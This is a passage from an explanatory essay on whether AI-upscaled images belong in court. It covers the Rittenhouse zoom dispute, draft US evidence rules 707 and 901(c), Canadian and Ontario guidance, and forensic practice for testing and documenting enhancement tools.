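Fredericks contrasted the Topaz program with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, three ordinary ways to enlarge an image. Forensic analysts have used these methods for decades, and the results are reproducible in different programs. But ordinary enlargement had caused a courtroom dispute more than two years before the Puloka ruling.

In November 2021, Kyle Rittenhouse stood trial for shooting three people, two fatally, in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Prosecutors wanted to enlarge parts of the video evidence on an iPad. Defence lawyers objected that Apple's software adds pixels using "logarithms" and shows "what it thinks is there", as The Independent's *Kyle Rittenhouse trial* reports. Judge Bruce Schroeder barred the prosecutors from pinching to zoom and suggested that they call an expert to explain the feature. He admitted that he was unfamiliar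 with the technology, according to CTV News' *Blow up at Rittenhouse trial over enlarging photos and video*.

One prosecutor pointed out that the defence's own video analyst had enlarged footage with similar software, FOX6's *Kyle Rittenhouse trial* reports. The judge eventually let the jury weigh an enlarged image, but warned that a conviction could "fall like a house of cards" if the method proved unreliable, according to NBC Chicago's *Rittenhouse Trial Judge Allows Jury to Weigh “Pinch-to-Zoom” Enlarged Image Evidence*. The jury acquitted Rittenhouse, so no appeals court ruled on the issue.

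The defence was right that zooming creates new pixels, but interpolation uses no training examples, so it has no learned tendency to draw a gun or a letter. Nearest-neighbour enlargement repeats each measured pixel. On the strip, it turns (1, 0) into 1100 and (1/2, 1/2) into four equal greys, so anyone can read the original measurements back from the result. Bilinear interpolation gives each new pixel a brightness between those of its neighbours. Mind Matters (2021) reasonably concluded that such zooming changes pixels but the picture as a whole "stays honest".

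When a disputed object is only a few pixels wide, smoothing can make it look thicker or close a narrow gap. Fredericks cited the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, which considers nearest-neighbour enlargement the most accurate for small objects because it distorts their shape and size less. An analyst can also enlarge the same frame in all three ways and check whether the disputed detail appears in each.

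The defence's description of Apple's zoom would fit a generative upscaler quite well. Some phones now use one for distant photographs, so a lawyer may need to ask what the camera had already added before anyone enlarged the picture.

### Rules in preparation

Rule 702 already requires expert witnesses in US federal courts to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI tools they use. The rule does not clearly apply when someone without expertise presents AI output. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

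A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to such output. The judiciary published a first version for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that it had redrafted the rule but would not yet put it forward. The new draft requires advance notice to the other side and, normally, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

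The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges consider whether the training data suits the case, whether anyone has tested the process in similar circumstances, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the result. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the court should usually reject the evidence. But an expert may overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. This approach suits upscalers better than Frye does, because it addresses errors directly.

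The rule may not cover an upscaled picture, because it applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. A sharpened image of a number plate arguably qualifies, since a witness who worked out the characters from the same blur would be giving an expert opinion. It is harder to argue that a brightened and sharpened street scene qualifies, although it may contain as much generated detail.

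Bloomberg Law calculated in May that no version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 could take effect for more than three years (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026). The committee met again in October, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Bellin proposes treating AI output as hearsay. Witnesses generally may not repeat what another person told them, and he would extend this rule to AI output while still admitting some of it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considers hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. An upscaled picture is also difficult because it amounts to thousands of separate claims about a scene, with no indication of which are guesses.

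The committee is also drafting a Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party that alleges fabrication by generative AI would first have to present evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the committee's reporter has proposed eight kinds of fact that could support such an allegation, including the absence of the original file when a party offers a derived copy, and the party's known use of generative AI. Anyone who submitted an upscaled picture without its original could therefore be challenged on two grounds, even if they had acted honestly. This draft is also on hold, partly because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a photograph, video or recording challenged as a deepfake.

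The Canadian Judicial Council gave Canadian judges more specific advice on 20 October 2026, when it released guidance on digital evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidance is not binding. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that judges should ask whether the original of an enhanced recording is available, whether the enhancement could have changed a face or another important detail, and whether it only improved clarity or filled in missing information. The last question is close to the distinction between recovered and generated detail, but an upscaler can do both in the same picture, so the witness would have to answer it for each detail that matters.

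Lee also describes two Ontario rulings from 2025 that concern possible manipulation. In *R. v. Medow*, the court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. In *R. v. Cheng*, the court agreed that, because electronic records might be manipulated, courts should be careful in deciding how much weight to give exhibits. Neither ruling settles when a court should accept enhancement that a party discloses.

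*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario's proposed civil rules would let a court require a party offering disclosed AI evidence to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to provide proof of validity and reliability. Undisclosed AI-generated material would be presumptively inadmissible. Judges could not automatically demand the prompts, which may reveal a lawyer's strategy, but they could refuse the evidence if a party kept them secret. The prompt matters a great deal when someone sharpens a picture with a chatbot, because "Sharpen this" and "show the gun in his hand more clearly" could produce different objects from the same blur.

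### Enhanced pictures as an aid

There is a reasonable case for letting an expert show the jury an enhanced picture beside the original, if the expert names the program and gives its error rate on similar footage. People cannot use all the information in a poor picture. In an experiment described earlier, software could still compare small faces when people were only guessing, so suitable processing might help jurors see something the camera did record. Excluding enhanced pictures can also hurt defendants, who sometimes depend on bad footage to support their account, as Puloka did.

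The arrangement works best if jurors use the enhanced picture only to learn where to look in the original, then check whether the object is visible there too. If they still cannot see it, the enhanced picture is their only evidence for the object, and its reliability depends on the enhancement method's error rate.

The error rate has to be for the question the jury must answer. An upscaler may restore most of a street scene well and still make a phone look like a gun. Measuring how often that happens would require testing it on footage of phones and guns, from similar cameras at similar distances. For a number plate, the expert could give the jury a list of possible readings with their probabilities instead of a sharp picture.

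Judges can tell jurors to treat the picture with caution, and the Canadian guidance suggests such instructions or limiting the picture to demonstration use. But an instruction does not show jurors which parts the program generated. It also comes too late for an eyewitness who has already seen the sharpened version and may confuse it with what they remember. A court could reduce that danger by hearing the witness before showing them the picture.

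These objections justify strict conditions but not a permanent ban. Topaz's program did not meet such conditions in 2024 because the person who used it could not explain how it worked or what data it was trained on.

### Working practice

The forensic and legal sources largely agree on how to handle an enhanced picture. The first requirement is to keep the original camera file, not a screenshot or a copy from a messaging app. Lee reports that the Canadian guidance encourages parties to preserve files in their native format if a dispute over authenticity is foreseeable.

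Investigators also need to record the tool and its settings. For a generative upscaler, a useful record would include the version, any text prompt and the random seed (the number that sets the starting noise). Without the seed, another expert who repeats the process may get a different face. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, as quoted by CasebriefsCo, warns that with machine-learning methods "it can be challenging to identify what processes were applied". This can be even harder if an online service replaces its model between the investigation and the trial.

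The tool then needs a test on comparable pictures with known answers. For a number plate, investigators could film known plates with the same camera, at the same distance and in similar light, and count how many the tool gets wrong. Even if the tool makes no errors on 20 plates, its true error rate could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With no errors on 100 plates, that limit falls to 3 percent.

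Investigators should treat an upscaled image as a lead. If detectives read a possible plate number in it, they can look for independent evidence, such as a parking record that places the car nearby. If they find none, they can return to the original image and list the other plates that fit it.
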